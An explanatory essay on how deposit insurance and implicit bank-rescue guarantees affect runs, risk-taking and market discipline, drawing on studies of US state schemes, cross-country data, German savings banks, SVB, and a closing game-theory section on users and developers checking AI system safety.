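Banks take deposits that people can withdraw at any time and lend most of the money for years. This works as long as only a few depositors want their money at once. In 1983 the economists Douglas Diamond and Philip Dybvig published a model of how this arrangement can fail even at a sound bank.

Suppose 100 people each deposit 1 in a bank, which keeps 20 in cash and lends 80. Each unit it lends brings back 1.2 if the bank waits, but only 0.7 if it has to sell the loan early. Normally 20 people need their money early. They take the cash, the loans later bring in 96, and the other 80 people get 1.2 each. But if all 100 ask for their money at once, the bank can raise only 20 + 56 = 76. The first 76 people in the queue get their money and the last 24 get nothing.

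The best choice for each depositor therefore depends on what the others do. If the others wait, someone who doesn't need the money yet should wait too, and get 1.20 instead of 1. If the others rush to the bank, someone who waits gets nothing. Both outcomes are Nash equilibria, meaning nobody can do better by changing only their own choice. So a bank can fail just because people expect it to.

Insurance removes the bad outcome, because a depositor who is sure of getting at least 1 has no reason to join the queue. There is then no run, and the insurer never has to pay. But the guarantee must be visible to work, since it can't keep anyone out of the queue if nobody has heard of it. In Trammell's model of an AI laboratory, by contrast, safety work did the most good when the laboratory failed to notice it. Depositors must also believe the guarantee, because if they suspect that the insurer might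 run out of money, they again have a reason to be first in line.

Insurance costs nothing in the model because the bank's loans carry no risk and the banker has no decisions to make. Calomiris and Jaremski (2016), in *Deposit Insurance*, discuss a further objection, by the economist Charles Jacklin. Savers could hold shares in the bank and sell them to one another when they needed cash, and then nobody could start a run. One explanation for why banks promise to repay on demand instead is that the promise disciplines bankers. Depositors who spot trouble first get all their money out, so they have a reason to watch the bank. On this view, the same promise makes runs possible and encourages depositors to keep watch, so insurance reduces the risk of runs but also weakens depositors' reason to monitor the bank.

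### How insurance weakens market discipline

Market discipline is the pressure that depositors and investors put on a bank when they watch its risks and can withdraw their money or charge more for it. Suppose a bank holds 100 and owes its depositors 95. A safe plan returns 100, which leaves 5 for the owners. A gamble returns either 120 or 70 with equal probability. The gamble is a bad investment because it returns only 95 on average.

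If the deposits are fully insured, the owners may still prefer the gamble. When it succeeds, they keep 120 − 95 = 25. When it fails, they get nothing and the insurer pays the missing 25. On average, the owners get 12.5, more than twice what the safe plan brings, and the insurer loses 12.5.

Uninsured depositors who expect the gamble will ask for a higher return. They get only 70 if it fails, so to average 95 they need a promise of 120 if it succeeds. That would take everything the bank has, so the owners go back to the safe plan.

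| | Owners | Depositors | Insurer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe plan | 5 | 95 | 0 | 100 |
| Gamble, insured deposits | 12.5 | 95 | −12.5 | 95 |
| Gamble, uninsured deposits | 0 | 95 | none | 95 |

This discipline works only if depositors can see the gamble in time. If they accept 95 because they expect the safe plan, and the owners then switch, the owners again expect 12.5 and the depositors bear the loss. Silicon Valley Bank, which failed within two days in March 2023, had mostly business clients with more than the insured $250,000, so they had good reason to watch it. Its fixed-rate bonds lost value as interest rates rose, yet by the time the depositors fled, the bank was already insolvent. (The US government then repaid even the uninsured deposits, and people who expect such a rescue have less reason to watch.)

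Owners of an insured bank may also have reasons to avoid the gamble, such as their own stake in the bank. If the bank owed 80 instead of 95, the owners would get 20 from the safe plan and an average of 20 from the gamble, so they would gain nothing by gambling. With any debt above 80, the gamble pays them more on average. This is why regulators make banks fund part of their lending with the owners' money, known as capital.

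Future profits are another reason for caution. Suppose the owners expect later profits worth V if the bank survives. The safe plan is then worth 5 + V to them and the gamble 12.5 + V/2, so they choose the safe plan if V is more than 15. Insured deposits are a cheap and steady source of money, which may raise V. Insurance can therefore encourage both caution and recklessness, and we need evidence to tell which effect is larger.

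### Deposit insurance in eight American states

Eight American states passed deposit insurance laws between 1907 and 1917, before the federal scheme of 1933. Most were farming states with many small banks that depended on one or two crops. Each year, member banks paid a very small fraction of their deposits into a fund that was supposed to repay the depositors of any member that failed. The states did not guarantee the funds.

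Only state-chartered banks could join. Federally chartered national banks served the same towns without the insurance. *Stealing Deposits* (Calomiris and Jaremski, 2016) uses this division to estimate the effects of insurance. Its bank-level data cover 9,027 state banks and 1,925 national banks from 1900 to 1920, with insured banks in Kansas, Nebraska and South Dakota.

Deposits at insured banks might have grown only because the whole state was prospering, so the study compared these banks with national banks in the same state. State banks might also have been outgrowing national banks everywhere, so the study subtracted the difference in growth between the two in neighbouring states without insurance. For example, if insured banks grew by 40%, national banks in the same state grew by 10%, and state banks in the neighbouring states outgrew national banks by 5 percentage points, the estimated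 effect would be 40 − 10 − 5 = 25 percentage points.

By this method, insurance raised deposits at the average insured bank by about 31% and loans by about 25%. Part of the 31% comes from counting transfers twice, because a deposit that moves from a national bank to an insured one lowers the national bank's deposits and raises the insured bank's. Calomiris and Jaremski's estimates imply that deposits rose by about 16% at insured banks and fell by about 14% at national banks in the same states. Small banks gained the most.

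Insured banks also became less able to survive a bad year. Relative to the comparison banks, their cash fell by 3.5 percentage points as a share of assets and their capital by 2.6 points. National banks in the same states built up both.

The study also tested whether depositors still checked how risky their bank was. At uninsured state banks, deposits grew more slowly if the bank had lent out a large share of its assets, owned a lot of property (often from foreclosures) or had little capital. At insured banks, these warning signs hardly mattered, although capital still had a small effect.

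Depositors seem to have responded when the insurance began operating rather than when the laws passed. Nebraska and South Dakota both passed insurance laws in 1909, but these took effect only after further legislation, in 1911 and 1916. State banks there had no unusual jump in deposits until the insurance funds were running. This makes it less likely that some other change around 1909 explains the results.

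### When crop prices fell

During the First World War, crop prices almost doubled, and farmers borrowed to plant more. Total bank deposits grew by 139% between 1914 and 1919 in the four states that had adopted insurance first, compared with 90% in neighbouring states without it. Insured banks grew fastest, and reduced their cash and capital most, in counties whose crops had gained the most value. When Calomiris and Jaremski accounted for this pattern, the remaining effect of insurance on deposits was about a third as large as before and might have been due to chance.

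A study of the schemes before the war would have found a milder problem. Insured banks' capital had already fallen by 2.2 percentage points, but their cash had fallen by only 0.4. The banks already had an incentive to take risks because they were insured, and the boom then gave them the opportunity.

Crop prices collapsed after 1920, and deposits and loans fell much further at insured banks than at uninsured state banks nearby. The insurance funds could cope with a few scattered failures, but not with a price collapse that hit many members at once. The stronger banks left by switching to national charters, so the funds lost their contributions. In Kansas, where membership was voluntary, state banks outside the scheme had capital worth 17% of their assets in 1920, compared with 13% for members. TRUSTe's privacy seal similarly attracted untrustworthy websites.

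All eight state deposit insurance funds failed in the 1920s, and some depositors lost money under every fund except Texas's. According to Calomiris and Jaremski's review, loan losses were much higher in the insured systems than among national banks in the same states or state banks in neighboring states.

This is the closest historical case of people relying on a visible protection more than it justified. Depositors noticed the insurance, moved their money and stopped checking the banks' condition. The banks became riskier, and supervisors did not make up for it. The depositors' mistake, though, was mostly to trust the fund. Depositors who are certain to be repaid in full have no reason to study a bank's loans, but these depositors had reason to ask whether a small fund could repay people across a whole state.

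The evidence has gaps. Banks did not report the interest they paid, so Calomiris and Jaremski can only presume that insured banks attracted depositors with higher rates. A 2015 paper by Felipe Aldunate, which they discuss, compared three pairs of states and also found faster deposit growth at insured banks, but no effect on risk-taking or failures. Aldunate looked at only one year before and one year after each scheme began, which may be too short to detect extra risk. Reviewers also disagree about what some earlier studies found. Calomiris and Jaremski cite work by Alston, Grove and Wheelock as showing that the farm slump caused more rural bank failures in states with insurance, while Anginer and Demirguc-Kunt cite the same researchers as finding that insurance had not increased failures.

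In 1932 Franklin Roosevelt warned that insuring deposits would make bankers and their customers careless, according to Calomiris and Jaremski's review. A year later, after thousands more banks had failed, his administration accepted federal insurance to get other banking reforms passed.

### Deposit insurance across countries

Few countries outside the United States had deposit insurance before the 1980s. As it spread, economists had more countries to compare. In *Does Deposit Insurance Increase Banking System Stability?*, Demirgüç-Kunt and Detragiache (2000) studied 61 countries from 1980 to 1997 and found that explicit insurance made a banking crisis more likely, especially where coverage was more extensive and institutions were weak. According to Anginer and Demirguc-Kunt, a later version of the study estimated that a country insuring deposits up to four times its annual output per person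 was five times as likely to have a crisis as one with a limit below its output per person.

Countries often adopt deposit insurance because their banks are in trouble, so insurance would be associated with crises even if it were harmless. To address this, Demirgüç-Kunt and Detragiache used adoption by neighbouring countries to predict which countries would adopt it. That helps only if a neighbour's decision is unrelated to the country's own banking troubles, which may not be the case because crises spread across borders. A 2022 study by Calomiris and Chen found that banks lent out more of their assets where insurance was more generous, but found no conclusive evidence that crises were more frequent or severe.

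In *Banking Instability and Deposit Insurance*, Ngalawa, Tchana and Viegi (2016) looked at why banks fail. They reasoned that insurance should be associated with fewer runs if it mainly prevents panic, and with more insolvency if it mainly encourages gambling. They concluded that the harm from gambling was larger than the benefit of preventing panic.

Both effects could also be real but appear at different times. *How Does Deposit Insurance Affect Bank Risk?* (Anginer, Demirguc-Kunt and Zhu, 2012) compared 4,109 listed banks in 96 countries over three calm years and three years of the global financial crisis. Its main measure was the z-score, which is roughly how far a bank's profit would have to fall to wipe out its capital, expressed as a multiple of the profit's usual yearly variation. A higher score means a safer bank. The paper also used daily swings in a bank's share price and an estimate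 of how much a bank in distress endangers its country's banking system.

The table shows how banks in countries with deposit insurance differed from banks in countries without it, after adjusting for features such as the bank's size and the country's income.

| Measure | Calm years, 2004–2006 | Crisis years, 2007–2009 |
|---|---|---|
| Z-score | About 38% lower | About 25% higher |
| Daily share-price volatility (average 2.8%) | 0.6 points higher | 0.4 points lower |
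| Danger to the banking system (average 0.069) | 0.051 higher | 0.032 lower |

Insured banks were therefore riskier in calm years on all three measures and safer in the crisis. The evidence for the crisis years is strongest in share prices, whose volatility averaged 2.8% with insurance and 4.1% without it, even before any adjustment. But unadjusted z-scores were slightly lower with insurance even in the crisis. The z-score uses five years of profits, so a bank's score for 2007 still depends mostly on calm years.

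The study counts a country as insured only if it had a formal scheme in 2003 and depositors recovered all their money the last time a bank failed. A country with a scheme therefore counts as uninsured if its large depositors lost money. As a result, the table shows the effect of generous protection better than the effect of having any insurance.

Anginer and colleagues judge the overall effect to be harmful, because risk rose more in calm years than it fell during the crisis. But an average over six years is a poor guide to total harm. A bank's thin cushion in 2005 does harm only if something goes wrong, so the crisis years should probably count for more. Still, the risks banks took in 2005 may have made the crisis worse. Demirgüç-Kunt makes this point in the World Bank's *Deposit Insurance and the Global Financial Crisis* and writes that help during instability "may provide little comfort"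 if generous protection caused the instability.

Changes within one country allow a cleaner comparison, and several that Anginer and Demirguc-Kunt review point towards moral hazard. After Bolivia introduced insurance, its banks made riskier loans without having to pay depositors more. When German savings banks lost their government guarantees in 2001, they cut off credit to their riskiest borrowers. After the United States raised its insured limit from $100,000 to $250,000 in 2008, the banks that gained most from the change increased their risky lending on commercial property.

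### Evidence that insured banks take less risk

The sociologists Kim Pernell and Jiwook Jung argue in *Rethinking moral hazard* (2023) that economists have misunderstood why bankers take excessive risks. They suggest that bankers do so mainly when profits are hard to make, whereas the worked example assumes that owners always want more profit. A bank with a steady supply of cheap insured deposits is under less pressure to find profits, so it can afford to turn down dubious loans.

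A paper that tracked US banks from 1994 to 2015 found that government protection was more often associated with less risk-taking than with more. Axios' *Deposit insurance isn't the moral hazard you think it is* (2023) quotes the paper's finding that heavier dependence on insured deposits was generally associated with "a net reduced or neutral effect ...". Axios concludes that government involvement makes banks safer.

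That goes further than the evidence. Commercial banks in the United States had deposit insurance throughout these years, so the study could compare banks that depended on it to different degrees, but it could not observe the same banking system without it. A bank funded mostly by insured deposits may be a cautious local lender for other reasons. Regulators also watch deposit-taking banks more closely than investment banks such as Lehman Brothers, which failed in 2008. Still, if insured deposits always made bankers reckless, the banks with the most insured deposits should have looked worse, and they generally did not.

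Banks close to failure should have the strongest reason to gamble, because their owners have little left to lose. In the worked example, the gamble paid off only when debts were above 80% of assets. Yet Ben-David, Palvia and Stulz, in *How Important is Moral Hazard for Distressed Banks?*, report that distressed US banks reduced both their debt and their visible risks, in 1985–1994 and again in 2005–2014. Regulators may have forced them to, or managers may have wanted to save their jobs. In either case, the owners may still have wanted to gamble, but the banks' safety depends on what the banks did, and on average they did not gamble.

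In the model in *Bank Fragility and the Incentives to Manage Risk*, wider deposit insurance encourages more banks to start managing their risks, but the banks that manage risk do so less thoroughly.

### Does supervision explain the disagreement?

If supervisors can stop banks from gambling, deposit insurance should do harm only where supervisors are weak. Anginer and colleagues tested this by grouping countries by how many powers their supervisors had, such as the right to replace a bank's managers. Where supervisors had more powers, full insurance had no clear effect on the risk to the banking system in calm years and reduced that risk during the crisis. Where supervisors had fewer powers, full insurance was associated with more risk in both periods.

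These results fit the theory well, but only about 2% of the study's observations came from countries with full insurance, so a few countries may account for the results. Also, the index counts supervisors' powers but does not measure whether they use them.

An older American comparison supports the same conclusion. Before the Civil War, a small group of banks in Indiana had unlimited liability for one another's debts and the authority to supervise one another. Calomiris and Jaremski call this system successful, and it spread to Ohio and Iowa. New York instead collected contributions into a fund and relied on officials with little power to discipline banks. Its system and the two that copied it became insolvent. The Indiana banks also had a strong reason to stop one another from gambling, because they would have had to pay for the losses themselves. That reason weakens as the number of members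 grows, and the later state schemes, with hundreds of members, followed New York's model.

Government supervisors have no money of their own at stake. Calomiris and Jaremski suspect that many governments want insured banks to take risks, for example by lending to homebuyers or to well-connected companies, and keep supervision weak on purpose. If so, telling these governments to combine insurance with strict supervision is unlikely to help. The cross-country results also become harder to interpret, because countries with strong supervisors may have adopted insurance for different reasons than other countries did.

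Supervision cannot explain all of the disagreement. One study found that banks took more risk after the US insurance limit rose in 2008, while Pernell and Jung found less risk in the same country, over overlapping years and under much the same regulators. But the first study followed banks whose coverage had suddenly increased, whereas Pernell and Jung compared banks that depended on protection to different degrees. The first is better evidence of what a change in insurance does, while the second shows that heavily insured banks need not be the riskiest.

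Insurance raised risk most clearly where banks had a tempting gamble available, little capital and supervisors who did not stop them, as in the farming states during the war. It helped most when depositors were frightened and believed that the insurer could pay. In one study that Anginer and Demirguc-Kunt review, a Danish reform that limited coverage halved the deposits above the new limit, which suggests that insurance can keep a lot of money in place. But in Portugal, depositors began to move their savings between banks during the country's debt crisis, after news that insured depositors in Cyprus might lose part of their money.

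## Too big to fail: guarantees that nobody has promised

Deposit insurance is a written promise, but lenders to the largest banks often expect a rescue that no law or contract requires. Economists call this expectation an implicit guarantee. It can weaken lenders' caution as much as a written promise does, although nobody has decided how far it extends or what banks should pay for it.

### Why governments rescue large banks

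When a large bank fails, it has to sell its assets quickly, which lowers the value of similar assets at other banks. Firms that were counting on its money may fail too. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial authorities around the world, describes how this damage leads governments to step in in its *Evaluation of the Effects of Too-Big-To-Fail Reforms* (2021).

Suppose rescuing a bank would cost taxpayers 20 and letting it fail would cost the economy 100. The government wants lenders to believe it will never pay, because they would then watch the bank more closely. But if the bank gets into trouble anyway, paying 20 is cheaper. Lenders can work this out in advance, so a minister who rules out rescues may not be believable, even if sincere.

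The finance professor Darrell Duffie compares the economy to a hostage for whom the government pays a ransom. When Royal Bank of Scotland was close to insolvency, the British government invested £46 billion in it. Duffie (2020) points out in *Still Too Big to Fail?* that rescues in the 2008 financial crisis generally wiped out shareholders, but creditors got all their money back. Lenders had expected to be repaid, so before 2008 they charged giant banks only about 0.1 percentage points more than a safe rate for one-year loans, even though these banks were deeply in debt.

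Governments have tried to keep lenders unsure which firms they would rescue. *The End of Market Discipline?* (Acharya, Anginer and Warburton, 2016) describes an American policy of "constructive ambiguity", under which officials avoid announcing whom they would save and sometimes let a firm fail. In 2008 the government saved the insurer AIG but not the investment bank Lehman Brothers. Doubt makes the guarantee less valuable but doesn't remove it, since lenders who think a rescue is 80% likely can still ignore four-fifths of their possible loss. Lenders might also come to think a rescue likely for an AI company that many hospitals and banks depended on.

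### Inferring a guarantee from interest rates

*Bailout Expectations, Default Risk and the Dynamics of Bank Credit Spreads* (Falasconi, 2025) starts from the relation that a lender's expected loss is the chance that the bank defaults, times the chance that nobody rescues it, times the share of the loan lost without a rescue. Suppose a bank has a 2% chance of defaulting within a year, and its lenders would lose 60% of their money if nobody rescued it. If they expect no rescue, they need 2% × 60% = 1.2% in extra interest. If they think a rescue is 90% likely, they need only 0.12%. On debts of $100 billion, that expectation saves the bank $1.08 billion a year.

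Researchers use the interest rate to infer how likely lenders think a rescue is. If this bank paid 0.3% extra, its lenders would be acting as if the chance of no rescue were 0.3/1.2, or 25%. The 2% chance of default is hard to establish, because a low interest rate may just mean that the bank is safe. Researchers can estimate that chance from share prices. If shareholders expect to lose everything even in a rescue, share prices reflect the danger of failure but not the help that creditors expect. Lenders also want some payment for bearing risk, on top of their expected loss, so probabilities calculated this way are not plain forecasts.

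An implicit guarantee also makes extra risk cheaper for a bank. If the bank in the example doubles its chance of default to 4%, lenders who expect no rescue charge another 1.2 percentage points. Lenders who think a rescue is 90% likely charge another 0.12 points, a tenth as much.

Acharya and colleagues looked for this pattern in American bonds traded between 1990 and 2012. They measured a firm's safety by its distance to default, which is roughly the gap between its assets and its debts, relative to how much the value of its assets fluctuates. The table shows how much firms' interest rates fell, in percentage points, when their distance to default rose by one standard deviation.

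| | Mid-sized firms | Largest tenth of firms |
|---|---|---|
| Financial firms | 1.05 | 0.21 |
| Firms in other industries | 0.56 | 0.49 |

The largest financial firms got only a fifth of the reward that mid-sized ones got for becoming safer. Size alone does not explain this, because large firms in other industries got nearly the same reward as mid-sized ones. Credit ratings provide similar evidence. The rating agency Fitch gave each financial institution two ratings, one that counted outside help and one that ignored it. Acharya and colleagues found that the interest on an institution's bonds depended on the first rating and not on the second.

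*Written Testimony of Deniz Anginer* (Anginer, 2014), a statement to a US Senate subcommittee, puts the average saving for the largest institutions over those years at about 0.3 percentage points, or $30 billion a year. The saving exceeded one percentage point in 2009.

Lenders' reaction to the failure of Lehman Brothers is less clear. Acharya and colleagues found that large firms' borrowing costs rose more than small firms' and became more sensitive to risk, as one would expect when a government lets a large firm fail. Hett and Schmidt (2013), in *Bank Rescues and Bailout Expectations*, used a different test, based on how debt and share prices move together, and found that market discipline almost disappeared after the failure. Governments also announced enormous support programmes within weeks of Lehman's collapse, so the results may depend on how soon after the collapse researchers measure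 the reaction.

### German savings banks lose their guarantee

A legal dispute in Germany made it possible to see how banks behave when they lose a guarantee, which comparisons between large and small banks cannot show. The country's savings banks, which belong to local governments, had an explicit public guarantee for their debts, so the case does not depend on lenders' guesses about a rescue. Commercial banks complained that the guarantee gave the savings banks an unfair advantage, and in July 2001 the European Union ordered an end to it. Existing debts stayed covered, and some new ones could still get cover until July 2005.

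Gropp, Gruendl and Guettler (2012), in *The Impact of Public Guarantees on Bank Risk Taking*, followed the business customers of 452 savings banks from 1996 to 2006. They calculated each borrower's risk of failure from the borrower's own accounts, so a savings bank could not improve the results by grading its customers leniently. After adjusting for local economic conditions, they found that borrowers' average safety score rose by 7.7% once the guarantee ended. The average loan shrank by 17.5%, or about €102,000. The gap between borrowers' interest rates and a safe rate widened by 0.88 percentage points, even though the borrowers were safer. Germany was in recession in 2002 and 2003, which should have made borrowers look riskier.

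The savings banks dropped risky customers and became choosier about new ones, and the second change was larger. Those that had lent to riskier borrowers before 2001 changed most, as we would expect from moral hazard, though they might also have drifted back towards the average without any change in the law. The average savings bank had only €1.8 billion in assets, so its creditors had little reason to think that the government would rescue it without a formal guarantee.

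The comparison group was 877 other German banks that never had the guarantee. Gropp and colleagues had no borrower records for these banks, so they compared z-scores for whole banks, where a higher score again means a safer bank. The typical score rose from about 24 to 40 at savings banks and fell from about 71 to 37 at the other banks.

In proportional terms, more than half of this relative improvement therefore comes from the other banks getting riskier. The recession may have caused that. But the other banks also lent more after 2001, and some of their new customers may have been firms that the savings banks had turned away. If so, ending the guarantee moved part of the risk to other banks, and the gain for the whole banking system was smaller than the gain at the savings banks.

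The evidence that lenders forced the change is weaker. In the twelve weeks after the decision, the extra interest on savings banks' bonds rose from 0.45 to 0.51 percentage points, while it hardly changed for the comparison group. The rise is small, and it is a little puzzling because bonds issued before the decision kept their guarantee. The savings banks also raised customer deposits from 60.0% to 62.8% of their funding and borrowed less from lenders who would have had to worry about a default. Deposit insurance still covered the depositors, so the banks replaced some of the protection they had lost with another kind.

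### What changed after the 2008 crisis

After the crisis, governments tried to make their refusals to rescue banks believable. They required the largest banks to hold more capital and let regulators impose losses on creditors. In a "bail-in", for example, regulators turn part of a failing bank's debt into shares so that the bank can keep operating without public money.

The Financial Stability Board found that the largest banks' funding advantage had fallen since 2012 but was still at least as high as before the crisis. *Did Too-Big-To-Fail Reforms Work Globally?* (Liberty Street Economics, 2020) explains one of the Board's estimates, which used returns on bank shares. Before the crisis, raising money from shareholders cost the largest banks 1.57 percentage points less than it cost other large banks. The gap grew to 2.37 points after the crisis and shrank to 1.37 once the reforms began.

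On these figures, the reforms did little more than undo the effect of the crisis. *The Decline of Too Big to Fail* (Berndt, Duffie and Zhu, 2025) found a clearer change. It estimates that, after accounting for the risk of insolvency, the largest American banks pay roughly 170% more for wholesale debt (money borrowed from professional investors) than before the crisis. According to the American Economic Association's *Still too big to fail?* (2025), the paper's model put the chance that the government would let creditors take losses at about 5% before the crisis and 10% to 20% afterwards. The chance of a rescue is still about 87% on average.

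This modest change in the odds of a rescue could more than double the cost of borrowing because lenders charge only for losses they expect to bear. When the chance of no rescue rises from 5% to 13%, their expected loss becomes 2.6 times as large, which is close to the increase that Berndt and colleagues found.

Their result is also compatible with the Financial Stability Board's. The funding advantage depends on how likely lenders think both failure and rescue are. Suppose lenders in 2006 saw a 0.2% chance that a large bank would fail, expected to lose 60% of their money if it failed without a rescue, and were 95% sure of a rescue. The guarantee would have lowered the bank's borrowing costs by 0.2% × 60% × 95%, or about 0.11 percentage points. If lenders later saw a 0.3% chance of failure and were only 87% sure of a rescue, the saving would be about 0.16 points. The advantage would have grown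 although lenders trusted the guarantee less. Lenders probably underestimated the danger before 2008, and the board warns against treating prices from those years as a reliable benchmark.

The exact probabilities deserve little confidence. In 2020 Duffie reported, from an earlier version of the same research, that the chance of a rescue had fallen from 65% to about 20%. The chance falls in both versions, but a creditor who believed the earlier figures would behave very differently from one who believed the later ones.

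Other evidence supports the direction of this effect. Falasconi estimates that large American banks' extra borrowing cost rose by 0.34 percentage points after 2010, with lower expectations of a rescue accounting for 0.28 points of the rise. Riskier assets and other weaknesses added 0.18, while stricter capital rules subtracted 0.12. The estimate relies on borrowing costs having stayed high while share option prices implied that default had become less likely.

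The 2016 version of Acharya and colleagues' study concluded that the Dodd-Frank Act, the main American reform law of 2010, had not changed expectations much, but the study's data ended in 2012. *The End of Market Discipline?* (Acharya, Anginer and Warburton, 2022) covered bonds traded up to 2020 and found that after 2012 large financial firms' borrowing costs were as sensitive to risk as those of smaller ones. Lenders may have waited to see whether regulators would put the law into practice.

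The Financial Stability Board also compared debts within the same banking group. Under most bail-in plans, lenders to the parent company take losses while the banks it owns keep operating. Since 2014, insuring the parent's debt against default has become more expensive relative to insuring the debt of its banks. The group's general health cannot explain the gap, since it affects both kinds of debt.

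Belief in the new rules varies between countries and over time. The funding advantage fell in Europe and the United States but not in Asia, and it was larger in countries with low public debt, whose governments can more easily afford a rescue. It also rose early in the COVID-19 pandemic, by 0.5 to 0.8 percentage points when estimated from share prices, although two of the board's four studies found no statistically significant increase. So lenders may take a no-rescue policy less seriously when a crisis makes rescues more likely.

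### When a guarantee makes owners more careful

Like deposit insurance, an implicit guarantee can also discourage risk-taking, because a bank that borrows cheaply has more future profit to lose. Gropp and colleagues, citing a 2003 paper by Cordella and Levy Yeyati, say that a guarantee could therefore increase or reduce risk-taking overall.

In the earlier example of an insured bank, the owners preferred the safe plan to the gamble when the bank's future profits were worth more than 15 to them. If a guarantee lowers borrowing costs enough to raise that value to 20, the safe plan is worth 5 + 20 = 25 and the gamble is worth 12.5 + 10 = 22.5.

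This works only if the owners lose the bank when the gamble fails. If a rescue lets them keep it, they keep the future profits either way, and the gamble is worth 32.5, compared with 25 for the safe plan. A guarantee that protects creditors but wipes out shareholders can therefore make owners more careful, but protecting shareholders too encourages them to gamble.

In Germany, the savings banks took less risk after they lost their guarantee, so the guarantee had apparently encouraged risk-taking more than caution. The savings banks were about as profitable as small commercial banks elsewhere in Europe, which makes the result more widely relevant. But local governments owned the savings banks, and the law required the banks to serve their communities by giving households and firms easy access to credit. Private shareholders might have worked harder to protect a valuable bank.

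### Taking the same risks together

A government may be willing to let one bank fail but not ten at once. Banks then have a reason to take the same risks as their competitors, because a bank that fails alongside others is more likely to get help. The economists Emmanuel Farhi and Jean Tirole made this argument in a 2012 paper, which Falasconi places among studies of how a government's inability to commit changes what banks do beforehand.

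Imagine two banks that can each lend to either property developers or shipping firms. Each industry has a 10% chance of collapsing each year, independently of the other, and a collapse ruins any bank that lends to it. If one bank fails, the other takes over its customers and the government lets the creditors lose 60% of their money. If both fail, the government rescues them.

| | Different industries | Same industry |
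|---|---|---|
| Chance that a given bank fails | 10% | 10% |
| Chance that it fails alone | 9% | 0% |
| Chance that both banks fail | 1% | 10% |
| Extra interest that lenders need | 5.4% | 0% |

A bank that copies its competitor saves 5.4% in interest and is no more likely to fail, so neither bank wants to lend to a different industry from the other. A supervisor who examined each bank separately would find nothing wrong, even though the chance of the whole banking system failing would have risen tenfold.

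The law can encourage this too. Anginer noted in the Senate testimony that under Dodd-Frank the Federal Reserve could still lend to a broad group of institutions, which might serve as a disguised rescue. An institution is safer as part of a group if help is easier to arrange for a group than for a single institution.

There is little direct evidence of how often banks act this way. The Financial Stability Board found that the assets of the world's most important banks had become gradually more similar since the early 2000s, but were less similar in countries that had gone further in preparing to close failing banks. This fits the theory, but banks may also hold similar assets because they follow the same rules or compete for the same customers, and the board did not attribute the trend to its reforms. Anginer acknowledged that estimates of the funding advantage leave out the cost of such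 collective risks.

### Silicon Valley Bank and the $250,000 limit

The failure of Silicon Valley Bank in March 2023 tested whether the US government would keep to its $250,000 limit on deposit insurance. The bank was the country's sixteenth-largest lender, and most of its clients had deposits above the limit.

Signature Bank in New York failed soon afterwards. The authorities then announced that every depositor at the two banks would get all their money back, whatever the size of the account. They also offered other banks emergency loans against high-quality bonds, counting the bonds at face value even though their market price had fallen far below it. In May, regulators seized and sold a third bank, First Republic. Adjusted for inflation, the three banks' assets exceeded those of the 25 American banks that failed in 2008 combined, according to Anginer and Demirguc-Kunt.

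A business with $5.25 million in one account has $5 million above the $250,000 deposit insurance limit. Suppose the bank has a 1% chance of failing in a year, and depositors would then lose 20% of their uninsured money. If the business expects the government to enforce the limit, its expected loss is $10,000 a year. If it thinks the government is 90% likely to repay everyone, its expected loss is $1,000. Spending $5,000 a year on watching the bank, or on spreading the money over several banks, makes sense in the first case but not in the second. The limit therefore restrains the business only if the business expects the government to enforce it.

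Silicon Valley Bank's depositors were evidently unsure of a rescue, or they would not have rushed to withdraw their money, but by then the bank was already insolvent. If depositors only half believe in a limit on deposit insurance, they can have too little reason to watch the bank in good years and still enough reason to panic in a bad one. The rescue did not remove the doubt, because it covered only the depositors of two banks, and those at First Republic had to guess whether they would be treated the same way.

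Anginer and Demirguc-Kunt expect the decision to strengthen belief in future rescues, with serious consequences. That is plausible, though the German case suggests that people can also come to believe that a guarantee has ended. Anginer and Demirguc-Kunt also point out that the rescues revived the question of whether to insure all deposits openly. Doing so would remove the guessing and make it easier to hold the government to account for the cost. Anginer had earlier criticised implicit guarantees for letting governments take on large commitments without asking a legislature for money, and proposed that governments regularly publish estimates of what the guarantees are worth. But unlimited insurance would also remove large depositors' reason to watch their banks.

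A limit holds only if people believe it, and announcing it more firmly will not make them believe it. Economists at the Minneapolis Fed have argued that policymakers protect the creditors of large banks because they fear the damage from a failure would spread, so creditors will stop expecting protection only when a failure threatens less damage. The German savings banks met this condition because each was small, served its own area and could have closed without endangering the country's banking system.

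## When each party leaves the checking to another

The fourth premise is that when people rely on an AI system more than its safety justifies, nobody else corrects the mismatch. Each party that could check the system can save time and money by leaving the checking to the others, much as insured depositors stop monitoring their bank. For a hospital's radiology system, these parties include the company that trained the general model, the company that adapted it for hospitals, the certifier that examined the product, the regulator that supervises the market, and the radiologist who looks at the result.

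### Users who check and users who don't

Bashir and colleagues study this problem with evolutionary game theory, which models how people come to copy the strategies that pay best. In their model, a developer and a user deal with each other over many rounds. The developer offers either a safe system, which costs more to build, or an unsafe one, which brings a penalty. Users have five strategies:

- Always use the system and never check it.
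- Never use it.
- Check every round, and stop using the system if it was unsafe in the round before.
- Check every round until the system has been safe several times in a row, then keep using it and check only occasionally.
- Check every round until the system has been unsafe several times in a row, then stop using it and check only occasionally whether it has improved.

Suppose a developer earns 10 when someone uses its system, safety costs 3, and the penalty for an unsafe system is 1. For the user, a safe system is worth 8, an unsafe one causes a loss of 4, and each check costs 1. Occasional checkers check every round for the first three rounds, then one round in four. The table shows average payoffs per round over ten rounds.

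| User's strategy | Safe system: user | Safe system: developer | Unsafe system: user | Unsafe system: developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never checks | 8 | 7 | −4 | 9 |
| Always checks | 7 | 7 | −1.4 | 0.9 |
| Comes to check only occasionally | 7.5 | 7 | −1.4 | 0.9 |
| Never uses the system | 0 | −3 | 0 | 0 |

An unsafe developer earns 9 a round from users who never check. Users who do check leave after the first round, so the developer earns 9 once, or 0.9 a round on average. A safe developer earns 7 from either kind of user. If a share x of users never check and the rest do, unsafe development pays when

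9x + 0.9(1 − x) > 7,

which is to say when x is above about 75%.

About a quarter of users can therefore protect all the others by checking, but each user would rather avoid the effort. When every developer is safe, users who never check get a payoff of 8 and those who always check get 7. In this example, users do better by never checking than by checking even occasionally once about 85% of developers are safe. If enough users then stop checking, developers start to benefit from unsafe development, users get hurt, and some go back to checking.

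Bashir and colleagues' simulations produced cycles of this kind when a check cost the user an eighth of the benefit of a safe system. When checks cost less, developers kept their systems safe. When a check cost a quarter of the benefit, users stopped checking, developers switched to unsafe systems, and users then stopped using AI altogether. Safe development survived higher checking costs when the simulated users learned from their own trial and error instead of copying one another, because some of them always kept checking.

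### How large a penalty has to be

A penalty above 3 removes the developer's incentive to be unsafe, however many users check. If the penalty is 4, for example, an unsafe developer earns 6 from users who never check, but it would earn 7 with a safe system.

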